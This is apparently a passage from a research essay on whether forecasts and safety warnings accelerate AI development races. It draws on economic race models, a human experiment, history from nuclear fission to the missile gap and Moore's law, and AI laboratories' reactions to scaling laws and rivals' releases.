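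A warning from A that proves the danger makes acceleration riskier for B. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced laboratories, so the warning also suggests that A is ahead and that B should try to catch up. B accelerates if it thinks A is sufficiently likely to be advanced. An advanced laboratory has more to lose from being chased, so it stays silent more often than a less advanced one with the same evidence. Because B knows this, it infers less progress from a warning than it otherwise would.

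In Ding's numerical example, 20% of evaluations find a danger, and 70% of those come from advanced laboratories. Catching up is worth 10 to B if A is advanced and nothing if it isn't. B loses 3 by accelerating, plus another 3 from extra risk once the danger is confirmed, so accelerating is then worthwhile only if the chance that A is advanced is at least 60%. A loses 3 from being chased if it is advanced and 1 otherwise. The loss from making a report is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12.

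Suppose a warning is worth 4 to A before costs, with 0.75 coming from making a shared accident less likely and 3.25 from an outside subsidy. If B never accelerated, advanced laboratories and others would report equally often, so 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories and B would want to accelerate. If B always accelerated, only 8.3% of advanced laboratories with evidence would report, compared with 25% of other laboratories with evidence. Advanced laboratories would then send about 44% of warnings, too few to make accelerating worthwhile for B.

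The equilibrium lies between these extremes. B accelerates after 60.61% of warnings, and exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, which leaves B indifferent between its two speeds. Ding also worked out what happens at other returns and when A can report to defenders confidentially:

| Return to A from a public warning | Advanced laboratories that report | Other laboratories that report | B accelerates after a public warning | Change in accident probability (percentage points) |
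|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no subsidy) | 3.41% | 5.30% | 11.36% | −0.0202 |
| 2.475 | 11.25% | 17.50% | 37.50% | −0.0394 |
| 4 | 18.18% | 28.28% | 60.61% | −0.0244 |
| 7 | 33.33% | 50.00% | 100% | +0.0767 |
| 4, with a confidential channel | 31.25% | 32.64% | 8.33% | −0.1593 |

The reporting rates cover only laboratories that have found a danger, and the last column compares each case with having no warnings. Defensive action lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and acceleration by B raises it by 4, so a warning reduces risk on average if B accelerates less than 75% of the time. A larger subsidy leads to more warnings but makes each one more likely to prompt B to accelerate. A return of 2.475 is best, and above 4.95 the warnings do more harm than good.

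In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident if there is no subsidy. A laboratory that pays to report and accepts the chance of being chased must expect the defensive action to outweigh the added danger, since it would suffer from the accident too. Warnings may not reduce the risk if a subsidy, favourable publicity or legal protection gives the laboratory a reason to warn other than preventing accidents. The same is true if the laboratory ignores harm to other people.

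The confidential channel does best even though the defence it prompts lowers the chance of an accident by 2 points instead of 3. An advanced laboratory that reports privately now gives up only 0.25 and avoids any chase. If B accelerated after more than 8.33% of public warnings, every advanced laboratory would report privately, and B would gain nothing from chasing the laboratories that still warned publicly. Reports therefore become more common and acceleration much rarer.

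These changes are small compared with the overall risk, which is 3.6% without warnings in the example. Even the confidential channel reduces that risk by only about one twenty-third. Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from real laboratories.

The mechanism would also be hard to detect in practice. As returns rise from 0.75 to 4, acceleration becomes five times as common, but the share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories stays at 60%. Someone who checked only the source and accuracy of warnings would conclude that nothing had changed. If acceleration costs some rivals more than others, the share rises slightly but still understates the change in their behaviour.

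Compulsory publication would remove the discount that B applies to voluntary warnings. In the example, 70% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, B would accelerate after every warning, and the chance of an accident would rise by 0.2 percentage points. An independent evaluator that publishes everything it finds might have a similar effect, since its results don't depend on which companies prefer to stay quiet.

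All of this assumes that B can still catch up. Ding notes that news of A's progress would discourage B if A's lead were insurmountable. The same news could therefore speed up a close competitor but lead a distant one to give up.

### When rivals can watch each other

Openness may also lead a company to slow down if it can see that its rival is slowing down too, an effect that a model with a single round of decisions cannot capture. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. A disaster would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain limit, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, there can be an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster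 is certain.

Faster monitoring doesn't always help, however. If each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational enough to stop, faster monitoring can make waiting for the rival to stop first more attractive. This can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped early, although even faster monitoring restores it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same economists, models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of it. One example compares two simple strategies, constant racing and one in which the firms eventually keep pace with safety knowledge. If the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5, only racing is an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, both strategies are. Above 1, racing is no longer an equilibrium. News that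 convinced both firms the danger was greater could therefore make restraint possible, even if their goodwill didn't change.

Secret progress makes restraint harder to sustain when the danger is moderate. If firms learn about each other's models only on release, a firm that abandons restraint can build a lead before its rival notices, so restraint lasts only if that delay is short enough. When the danger is high, restraint can last however long the delay, and when the danger is low, it fails even without one. Publishing tests of unreleased models would shorten the delay. Ding's model leaves out this reason to publish.

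### How people played the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of online participants played a simple race against each other for money. The paper appeared in July 2026, but data collection had begun by 2024. Each participant played a company that chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also paid more immediately. Against a safe opponent, it paid 2.4, compared with 1 for the safe choice. Against an unsafe opponent, it paid 2, compared with 0.6.

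The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level. Only a winner could then suffer a setback, which would wipe out all its earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

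The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The results supported neither of the two main predictions they had registered before collecting the data. People who faced a maximum risk of 90% did not play more safely than those who faced 60%, and a person's general appetite for risk did not predict unsafe play.

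The researchers added the 10% group later, after the early results differed from their model's predictions. This group behaved differently from the other two. The paper's discussion describes unsafe play decreasing as risk rises, but a figure caption describes it increasing.

They then explored what else might explain the choices. In their main analysis, the best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous move. After an unsafe move by the opponent, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, in the version that treats each influence separately. Unsafe opening moves also tended to precede more unsafe play later. Falling behind appeared to matter too, but despite the paper's title, the evidence for this is weaker because the direct effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed versions.

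Even the finding about opponents depends on the method. In the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, the player's own previous move was the strongest predictor of their next one, and the effect of the opponent's move narrowly missed statistical significance. The models in the main analysis also explain little of the variation between choices. The researchers caution that their estimates show only association, because both players' earlier moves influence each new one.

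The experiment supports the idea that people match a rival's risk-taking, which would help explain why a race is hard to slow down once it starts. It doesn't test whether information causes the race, because every participant could see the opponent's last move, progress and accumulated risk. The players were also members of the public facing a private loss, whereas in the models by Ding and by Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster hurts both sides.

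AI systems cannot yet stand in for people in this game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on it and found that models with similar overall rates of unsafe play could respond very differently to risk and to their opponents. Some recalled the rules well but had trouble tracking the state of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic or changing the labels for its answers could alter its choices, even when the game stayed the same.

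### The missing safety researchers and investors

Almost every player in these models is a developer or a state building the technology, and none is an independent safety researcher. The models can therefore show how a mixed actor might trade safety for speed, but not whether independent safety researchers respond to a forecast more than capabilities companies do. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each competitor supplies its own precautions. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety knowledge grows at the same rate whatever anyone learns about AI. The defenders in Ding's model react to a warning, but always by the same amount.

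These models also leave out investors. Emery-Xu and colleagues list their model's fixed budgets and fixed set of competitors as limitations. A forecast therefore cannot bring in new money or persuade another company to join the race. In Ding's model, B can only bring forward an investment it could already make. If news of progress mainly attracts capital, these models may understate its effect on the speed of the race.

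They may also understate the benefits. Suppose safety groups in Ding's example respond to warnings by improving the defence, so that each warning lowers the chance of an accident by 4 percentage points instead of 3. With the subsidy held at 3.25 and no confidential channel, B accelerates slightly more often, after about 64% of warnings, but the overall fall in accident probability grows from 0.0244 to 0.0642 percentage points. Improving the defence by a third thus makes the warnings reduce accident risk by more than two and a half times as much. The case for publishing therefore depends heavily on how safety groups respond, which the model takes as given.

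These models cover what a rival can do now, or signs of it, but none includes a public forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. Such a forecast reaches every developer at once and may not reveal who is ahead, so it need not create the danger that Armstrong and colleagues found when two teams learn they are level. It could still change how decisive the race seems, how dangerous the technology looks and how much money is available. In these models, the first two changes can push developers in opposite directions.

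## How did builders, rivals and the cautious respond to forecasts of earlier technologies?

The history of earlier technologies includes investors, public forecasts and independent groups, which race models mostly leave out. Archives sometimes also show what people privately believed and what they spent.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had recently fled to England from the Nazis, realised that if an atom struck by one particle gave off two, a hugely powerful chain reaction might follow. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Weart, reports that leading British physicists received the proposal coolly.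 They thought the chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind, and they found secrecy alien to science.

The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 made the forecast much more plausible. It now depended on whether a splitting uranium atom released enough neutrons to split others. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, doubted that it did and answered Szilard's request for secrecy with "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

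Szilard paid for his own experiment at Columbia with borrowed money, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history. By mid-March 1939, he, Fermi and their colleagues had found that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They sent their papers to *Physical Review*, then agreed to delay printing. Szilard's friends won support for the delay from two prominent British physicists, from Niels Bohr, from a competing group in Washington and from the journal's editor. Under their plan, journals would record when each paper arrived so that authors kept the credit, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately.

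The plan also needed Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris had already published the news that fission releases neutrons. In early April he replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, and then said he would publish. Weart gives several reasons, based partly on the team's later recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. His team expected someone else to break the agreement and publish first, which could cost them the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany. They also thought power stations were much closer than bombs, and an inaccurate American news release had convinced them that the secret was already out.

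On April 22, *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and two others wrote to the War Office. According to Weart, the paper set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Few historical cases show a published measurement prompting government action so directly. Only the groups in Paris and New York were then running this kind of experiment, so withholding the result might have delayed those programmes. But two chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and German physicists could have made the measurement later.

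Those who wanted caution had almost no resources. Szilard and Albert Einstein prompted the US government to set up a uranium committee, but it did very little. Szilard suggested that it pay young physicists extra for leaving their work unpublished. In April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings told the physicists to censor themselves if they felt they had to. They began that June, as France was falling to the German army. A committee run by the physicist Gregory Breit reviewed American papers on fission and held back the sensitive ones.

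The most important number may have been how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. In spring 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that it absorbs almost none, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Columbia persuaded Fermi to keep the result secret. German scientists later measured this incorrectly, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

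But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then a Red Army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals. He inferred from their absence that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too. The army recalled him from the front in 1943, according to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. By then, however, Soviet intelligence had confirmed that the Western project existed. Even before Flyorov wrote, Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had asked for a military nuclear programme, against the advice of leading Moscow scientists. Flyorov's letter may therefore have hastened the Soviet decision to build a bomb without being its main cause.

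The argument between Szilard and Joliot-Curie resembles present disputes over whether to publish dangerous AI results, including the fear that someone else will publish anyway. But a few dozen academics with small budgets controlled most of the information about fission, which is why some letters and telegrams nearly stopped its publication, whereas AI companies have shareholders and customers to satisfy. Szilard was both cautious and a builder, since his fear of a German bomb led him to seek secrecy and also to press the American government to support fission research.

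### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, American intelligence agencies had to forecast how many intercontinental missiles it would build. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) sets out the successive estimates:

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 possible by mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
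| February 1960 | 140–200 probable by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 in operation |

Even the last figure was too high. A later intelligence estimate, published by the State Department, put the total deployment of the first-generation missile at four launchers.

The agencies monitored Soviet test flights and had a fair idea of the missile's range and accuracy, but they had very little evidence of how many the Soviet Union was making. According to an internal briefing note from February 1961, the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers and gave them only because the threat was so important. They assumed that a country able to build a large force would build one. They later concluded that in 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for the next generation.

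People also misread the estimates. Until January 1960, the figures Congress heard described what the Soviet Union could build, and critics compared them with what the United States planned to build. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* adds that several parties benefited from high numbers. The Air Force consistently gave the highest estimates, John F. Kennedy used them in his 1960 presidential campaign, and Khrushchev exaggerated the Soviet arsenal.

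Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled in a WGBH interview, *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, that he took three or four weeks to find out that the missile gap favoured the United States. The build-up went ahead. His early 1961 budget review, published by the State Department, proposed adding $2.0 billion to a planned military budget of $41.8 billion, including $1.1 billion for nuclear forces and air defence. Kahan and Long (1972) write in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that Kennedy tripled the rate of construction of Polaris missile submarines and doubled production capacity for Minuteman, a land-based missile. When officials publicly exposed the gap as a myth, the administration kept the programme as a "hedge" in case the Soviet Union caught up.

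Later in 1961, McNamara estimated in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* that the Soviets had 25 to 50 launchers and would have 200 to 400 missiles by mid-1964. He still planned to have 1,000 Minutemen by 1967, while the Air Force wanted 2,600. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, had thought perhaps 400 would be enough. McNamara told WGBH that new missiles took five to seven years to arrive, so he had planned for the "most probable worst case" of Soviet production. In December 1962 he advised Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for nuclear forces "and double it and buy it", according to a transcript in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014).

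The estimate for mid-1961 had fallen by about 90%, but missile orders had not fallen to match. The forecast may never have mattered much, and Kennedy might have built a large force anyway. Or it may have prompted the start of production, which the habit of planning for the worst then kept going. The documents are consistent with both explanations. In either case, the correction affected spending far less than the original alarm appeared to.

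The same budget review proposed precautions. It found that destroying about a dozen sites would cut off all high-level command of American forces, and that the country relied on bombers and missiles it might have to use quickly or lose. McNamara asked for command systems that could survive an attack, so that a president would have time to decide whether an alarm was real. Money for these systems and for the extra missiles came from the same $1.1 billion.

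Historians disagree about how much the American build-up influenced the Soviet one. Kahan and Long argue that it was Khrushchev's main reason for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962, a quick and cheap way to narrow the gap. In *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) accept that each side paid attention to the other, but reject the wider idea that American programmes drove the arms race. They cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon which found that Soviet planners responded to American technical advances, but that the number of weapons they built depended mainly on the needs of their own defence industry. Many of the former officials whom Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne interviewed had helped run the policies in question, so their evidence calls for some caution. It also concerns the arms race over several decades, so it doesn't rule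 out Kahan and Long's account of Cuba.

An AI company that orders data centres years in advance has a problem much like McNamara's. It can test what today's models do, but it has to guess what its rivals will build, and guessing too low may seem worse than guessing too high. Unreleased models are harder to count than missiles, and the United States took nearly four years to estimate the number of Soviet missiles roughly correctly.

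### Japan's Fifth Generation and the Lighthill report

Governments have also responded to forecasts about AI itself. In 1981 Japan's trade ministry presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason and converse in ordinary language. The ten-year project began in 1982 and cost more than 50 billion yen. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million, of which the government paid roughly £200 million. The European Community started a joint research programme called ESPRIT, and American computer and chip companies pooled some of their research. The US military's research agency, DARPA, spent an extra $1 billion on computer research aimed at AI between 1983 and 1993, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002).

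The Japanese announcement came before these programmes but was only one of their causes. Japanese companies were already taking the market for memory chips from American ones, which would have alarmed Washington even without forecasts about AI. ESPRIT grew out of discussions with European electronics companies that had begun before the Japanese announcement. DARPA's managers had their own ambitions for AI, and the Japanese project helped them make their case to Congress. The forecast probably affected the size and timing of these programmes more than whether they happened at all.

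The Japanese project ended without reaching its most ambitious goals, and ordinary commercial computers overtook its specialised machines. As with the missile gap, budgets had grown in response to a rival that turned out to be weaker than expected. On the cautious side, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group formed by American computer scientists, warned against trusting unreliable AI with military decisions, but it had volunteers and a newsletter while DARPA had a billion dollars.

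Britain had reacted in the opposite way a decade earlier. Its Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an independent opinion. His 1973 report concluded that the field had fallen far short of its promises. He doubted that methods which worked on toy problems would cope with realistic ones, where the number of possibilities to search grows explosively. Most British universities then lost public funding for AI research, although a few groups survived, notably in Edinburgh. The council probably had doubts before it commissioned the report, so Lighthill may have given it a justification for cuts it was already inclined to make.

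Pessimism could reduce British AI funding quickly in 1973 because one public body controlled most of it. The cuts had nothing to do with AI safety. To have the same effect today, a pessimistic report would have to persuade many private investors at once, and some of them would see a chance to buy more cheaply.

### Moore's law as a shared schedule

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year. He extended the trend for ten years, to about 65,000 components. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Like METR's time horizons, Moore's trend was a line drawn through past results and was not presented as a law of nature.

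The American chip industry turned the trend line into a plan in the early 1990s. Making a new generation of chips takes new lenses, chemicals, masks and testing equipment from different suppliers, and a company that develops one of them too early has nobody to sell it to. Committees of engineers therefore wrote a roadmap that set a year for each generation and listed what every tool and material would have to achieve by then. Later editions coloured a requirement red if nobody knew how to meet it, which showed suppliers and public funders where research was most urgent.

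Companies then tried to beat the schedule. The roadmap's 1994 edition forecast chips with 180-nanometre features in 2001, and the 1997 edition moved the date up to 1999. Moore later called his law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Better technology and strong demand would have driven much of this progress anyway, and we can't know how fast chips would have improved without a roadmap. But the mechanism is unusually clear, because suppliers needed to know when their customers would be ready and the roadmap gave them a date. The international version ended in 2016, when shrinking chips had become far harder and few companies could still afford to do it.

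Few people thought faster chips were dangerous, so this case offers little evidence about precautions. It does weaken one argument for publishing forecasts, that builders learn little from them because they already know the technology. Chipmakers knew the trend better than anyone but still changed their plans, because they hadn't known one another's timing. AI developers don't publish a joint schedule, but their chip and electricity suppliers also need to know how much the developers will want and when.

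### Oil companies and global warming

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares forecasts made by scientists at Exxon, and later ExxonMobil, between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate. On average, they predicted warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, and they were at least as good as those from universities and governments. In public, the company spent years stressing how uncertain the science was.

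At least one oil company also used such forecasts to protect its own property. A 2015 *Los Angeles Times* investigation by Amy Lieberman and Susanne Rust found that in 1996 engineers at Mobil, which later merged with Exxon, allowed for rising seas and temperatures when they designed gas facilities off Nova Scotia. The following year Mobil placed an advertisement arguing that climate science was too uncertain to justify strict limits on emissions. The design allowance counts as a response to the forecasts, but it reduced only Mobil's own exposure.

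Secrecy explains only part of the public delay. Exxon's scientists published some of their projections in journals, and in 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Governments had a usable forecast but still moved slowly, because acting would impose early costs on powerful industries for later benefits shared by the whole world. Company campaigns that exaggerated the uncertainty made delay easier.

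Like the oil companies, AI developers see some of their own evidence before the public does. But unlike Exxon's temperature projections, which gave nobody a reason to drill faster, a forecast of more capable AI can attract investment because it describes a better product as well as a greater danger.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Did the builders already know? | Was a rival visible? | Did the cautious side have people and money ready? |
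|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Two groups had the key measurement | Germany was, but its progress was hidden | A few physicists, almost no money |
| Missile gap | The United States did not know Soviet numbers | Yes, and greatly exaggerated | Yes, within the military budget |
| Fifth Generation | They knew their own work, not Japan's prospects | Yes, and it advertised itself | Volunteers |
| Lighthill report | Researchers disputed the verdict | No | No organised safety effort |
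| Moore's law | They knew the trend, not each other's timing | Yes, Japanese chipmakers | No organised safety effort |
| Climate | Yes | Not an important factor | Scientists, with no control over energy spending |

The clearest pattern is that funding followed when builders could point to a rival, even if the rival was weak or its plans later failed. The two cases without an important rival brought a funding cut and a long delay. This fits the idea that a forecast speeds up development mainly by making somebody else look threatening. However, rivals often appeared at the same time as war, elections or lost markets, any of which could have increased funding.

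Knowing about the technology in advance made less difference than Paul Christiano's argument suggests. Builders who understood their own work well still reacted to news about other people's. Precautions advanced furthest in the Pentagon, where the official who worried about accidental war also controlled the budget. Szilard understood the danger earlier than almost anyone, but he had to borrow money for his experiment and wait more than a year for his colleagues to agree.

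These are only six episodes from five areas of technology, and all are famous. Historians write about forecasts that preceded a bomb or an arms race, but seldom about forecasts that were widely read and ignored. The list therefore probably exaggerates how often forecasts provoke a response, and the same selection could explain the pattern with rivals. A fairer test would take every prominent technology forecast published in a year such as 1960 or 1980, including those since forgotten, and trace whether budgets changed afterward.

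## Have AI developers changed their plans after scaling results and rivals' progress?

Leo Szilard pressed for American research on fission because he feared a German bomb. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described a similar effect of fear on AI companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher, has warned for over twenty years that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. In February 2023 Altman tweeted that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in the subject, helping the British company DeepMind get funded, and being "critical in the decision to start openai".

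### Did warnings found the laboratories?

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, spoke that summer at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who helped fund the institute, became one of DeepMind's first investors. The claim that Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel rests on participants' memories, which the *New York Times* journalist Cade Metz reported years later. Legg worked to build advanced AI even though he expected it soon and feared the outcome. In a 2011 interview, he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 and named AI as his top risk for the century.

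OpenAI's origins are better documented. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the danger. In May he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. The email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, gives both the danger and a rival as reasons. It doesn't mention Yudkowsky, and the evidence for his part in the decision is a tweet Altman wrote nearly eight years later. In OpenAI's launch announcement that December, its founders wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach, so they did not publicly base their plans on a date.

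The warnings probably affected who built AI, and perhaps how soon, more than whether anyone built it. Neural networks began winning image-recognition contests by wide margins in 2012, and Google, Facebook and Baidu soon began hiring the field's leading researchers. These companies would have kept developing AI without OpenAI, though nobody can say how quickly they would have reached large language models.

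### Who followed GPT-3?

Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws in January 2020, when most of them worked at OpenAI. Their results suggested that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make its model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Four months later OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its developers wrote that they had used this analysis to train "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical".

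Developers rarely name the finding behind a decision so plainly. But OpenAI produced this finding itself and could use it before anyone else read it, and Microsoft had already agreed in July 2019 to invest $1 billion in the company. The case shows that a scaling result shaped a model, but not that publishing the result changed anything.

The other laboratories are a better test than OpenAI of whether scaling results change developers' plans, and most of them were slow to respond to GPT-3. Huawei in China and Naver in South Korea announced models with about 200 billion parameters in April and May 2021, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs followed that August. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, described OpenAI as betting on a belief that its richer rivals, Google Brain and DeepMind, did not share, and he saw little sign that they were rushing to build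 something similar.

He was right about most laboratories, but at least one was responding privately. DeepMind announced Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, in December 2021. Its researchers reported in the accompanying paper that they had trained it in November and December 2020, about six months after GPT-3 appeared. Anyone relying on announcements would have put the delay at a year and a half. DeepMind didn't say whether GPT-3 prompted the project, but a company with its own chips and engineers could have gone from nothing to training the model in six months.

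The scaling laws were public, but few developers could pay for the computing power to use them. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, formed in July 2020 to build an open copy of GPT-3. Its largest model, released in February 2022, had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

### Chinchilla and the turn to more data

In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which corrected the advice that GPT-3's developers had followed. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula with two separate terms:

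L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is again the floor. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget of C operations can train a larger model only by using less text. Loss is lowest when a 1% increase in either N or D would reduce it by the same amount, which means αA / N^α = βB / D^β. Given the budget, the best N therefore grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D to C^(α/(α+β)).

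Hoffmann and colleagues found that α and β were similar, so both exponents are close to one half. A developer with ten times as much computing power should then make both the model and its training text about 3.2 times larger. To test this, the researchers trained Chinchilla with the same computing power as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most tasks, scoring over 7 percentage points higher on a broad exam-style test. Developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

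The number of tokens per parameter shows how practice changed:

| Model | Developer | Made public | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |
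| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 | 366 | 2.1 |
| LLaMA (largest) | Meta | February 2023 | 65 | 1,400 | 22 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | Meta | April 2024 | 70 | about 15,000 | about 214 |

BLOOM's developers left one of the best records of a response to new scaling results, although the model looks like an exception. BigScience, an international research collaboration, had started training it a few weeks before the Chinchilla paper came out. Its researchers wrote that they extended the run by 25 billion tokens in light of the revised scaling laws. They could not shrink a model they were already training, so they could change only the amount of training data.

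Google responded more fully with PaLM 2, according to its May 2023 report on the model. Its researchers repeated the Chinchilla analysis, also found that model size and training data should grow together, and made their largest model significantly smaller than its predecessor while using more computing power to train it. Meta's researchers cited Chinchilla too, but trained their smaller models on far more text than the formula recommends, because a small model costs less to run once it has users. That reasoning, rather than Chinchilla, accounts for most of the jump to 214 tokens per parameter, so the last row of the table overstates the paper's effect.

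These developers changed how they allocated a budget and recorded their reasons, but the changes don't show whether the budget grew. Chinchilla made each dollar of training more productive, which could have led companies to spend more or to reach the same quality for less.

### When scaling seemed to stall

Scaling results can also be disappointing. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, wrote that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting text, might be "hitting a wall". Major AI companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI had already changed direction by September 2024, when it released its first such model, o1, about two months before several press reports that pretraining was giving smaller gains.

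The loss figures that OpenAI released two years later support this account. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 scored 127, 142.5 and 149, although their losses were all between about 0.902 and 0.904.

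Pessimism about one technique slows a developer only if the developer has no other technique that looks promising. British universities lost funding for AI research as a whole after the Lighthill report, while AI companies in 2024 had a second method ready and moved their effort to it.

### When a rival ships first

Google had announced LaMDA, a conversational language model, in May 2021 but had not released it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within three weeks, the *New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and reassigned teams to build AI products. Google announced its own chatbot in February 2023, and in April it merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind.

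Google changed its plans after ChatGPT's release, although its engineers already knew what such models could do. Paul Christiano expected public information to matter least to builders in this situation. Google reacted because the release showed how many people wanted a chatbot and that OpenAI was willing to offer one. ChatGPT also threatened Google's search advertising, so the company had a strong reason to react even if it learned nothing about AI.

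OpenAI did much the same three years later. In early December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a code red in a staff memo that soon reached the press. He told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising and on agents for shopping and health. This moved people from some commercial projects to another, so it is good evidence that OpenAI changed its priorities but little evidence of whether it changed its total spending on capabilities.

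### The Navier–Stokes rumour

In September 2026 a company reacted to a rival's result that it had not even seen. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company gives its own account of how it found the answer:

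| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| September 1 | Staff hear rumours that someone has solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and start work on all the open ones |
| September 5 | Agents find a proof that the flow can break down, about 88 hours after the first agents started |
| September 6 | OpenAI finishes checking the proof by computer |
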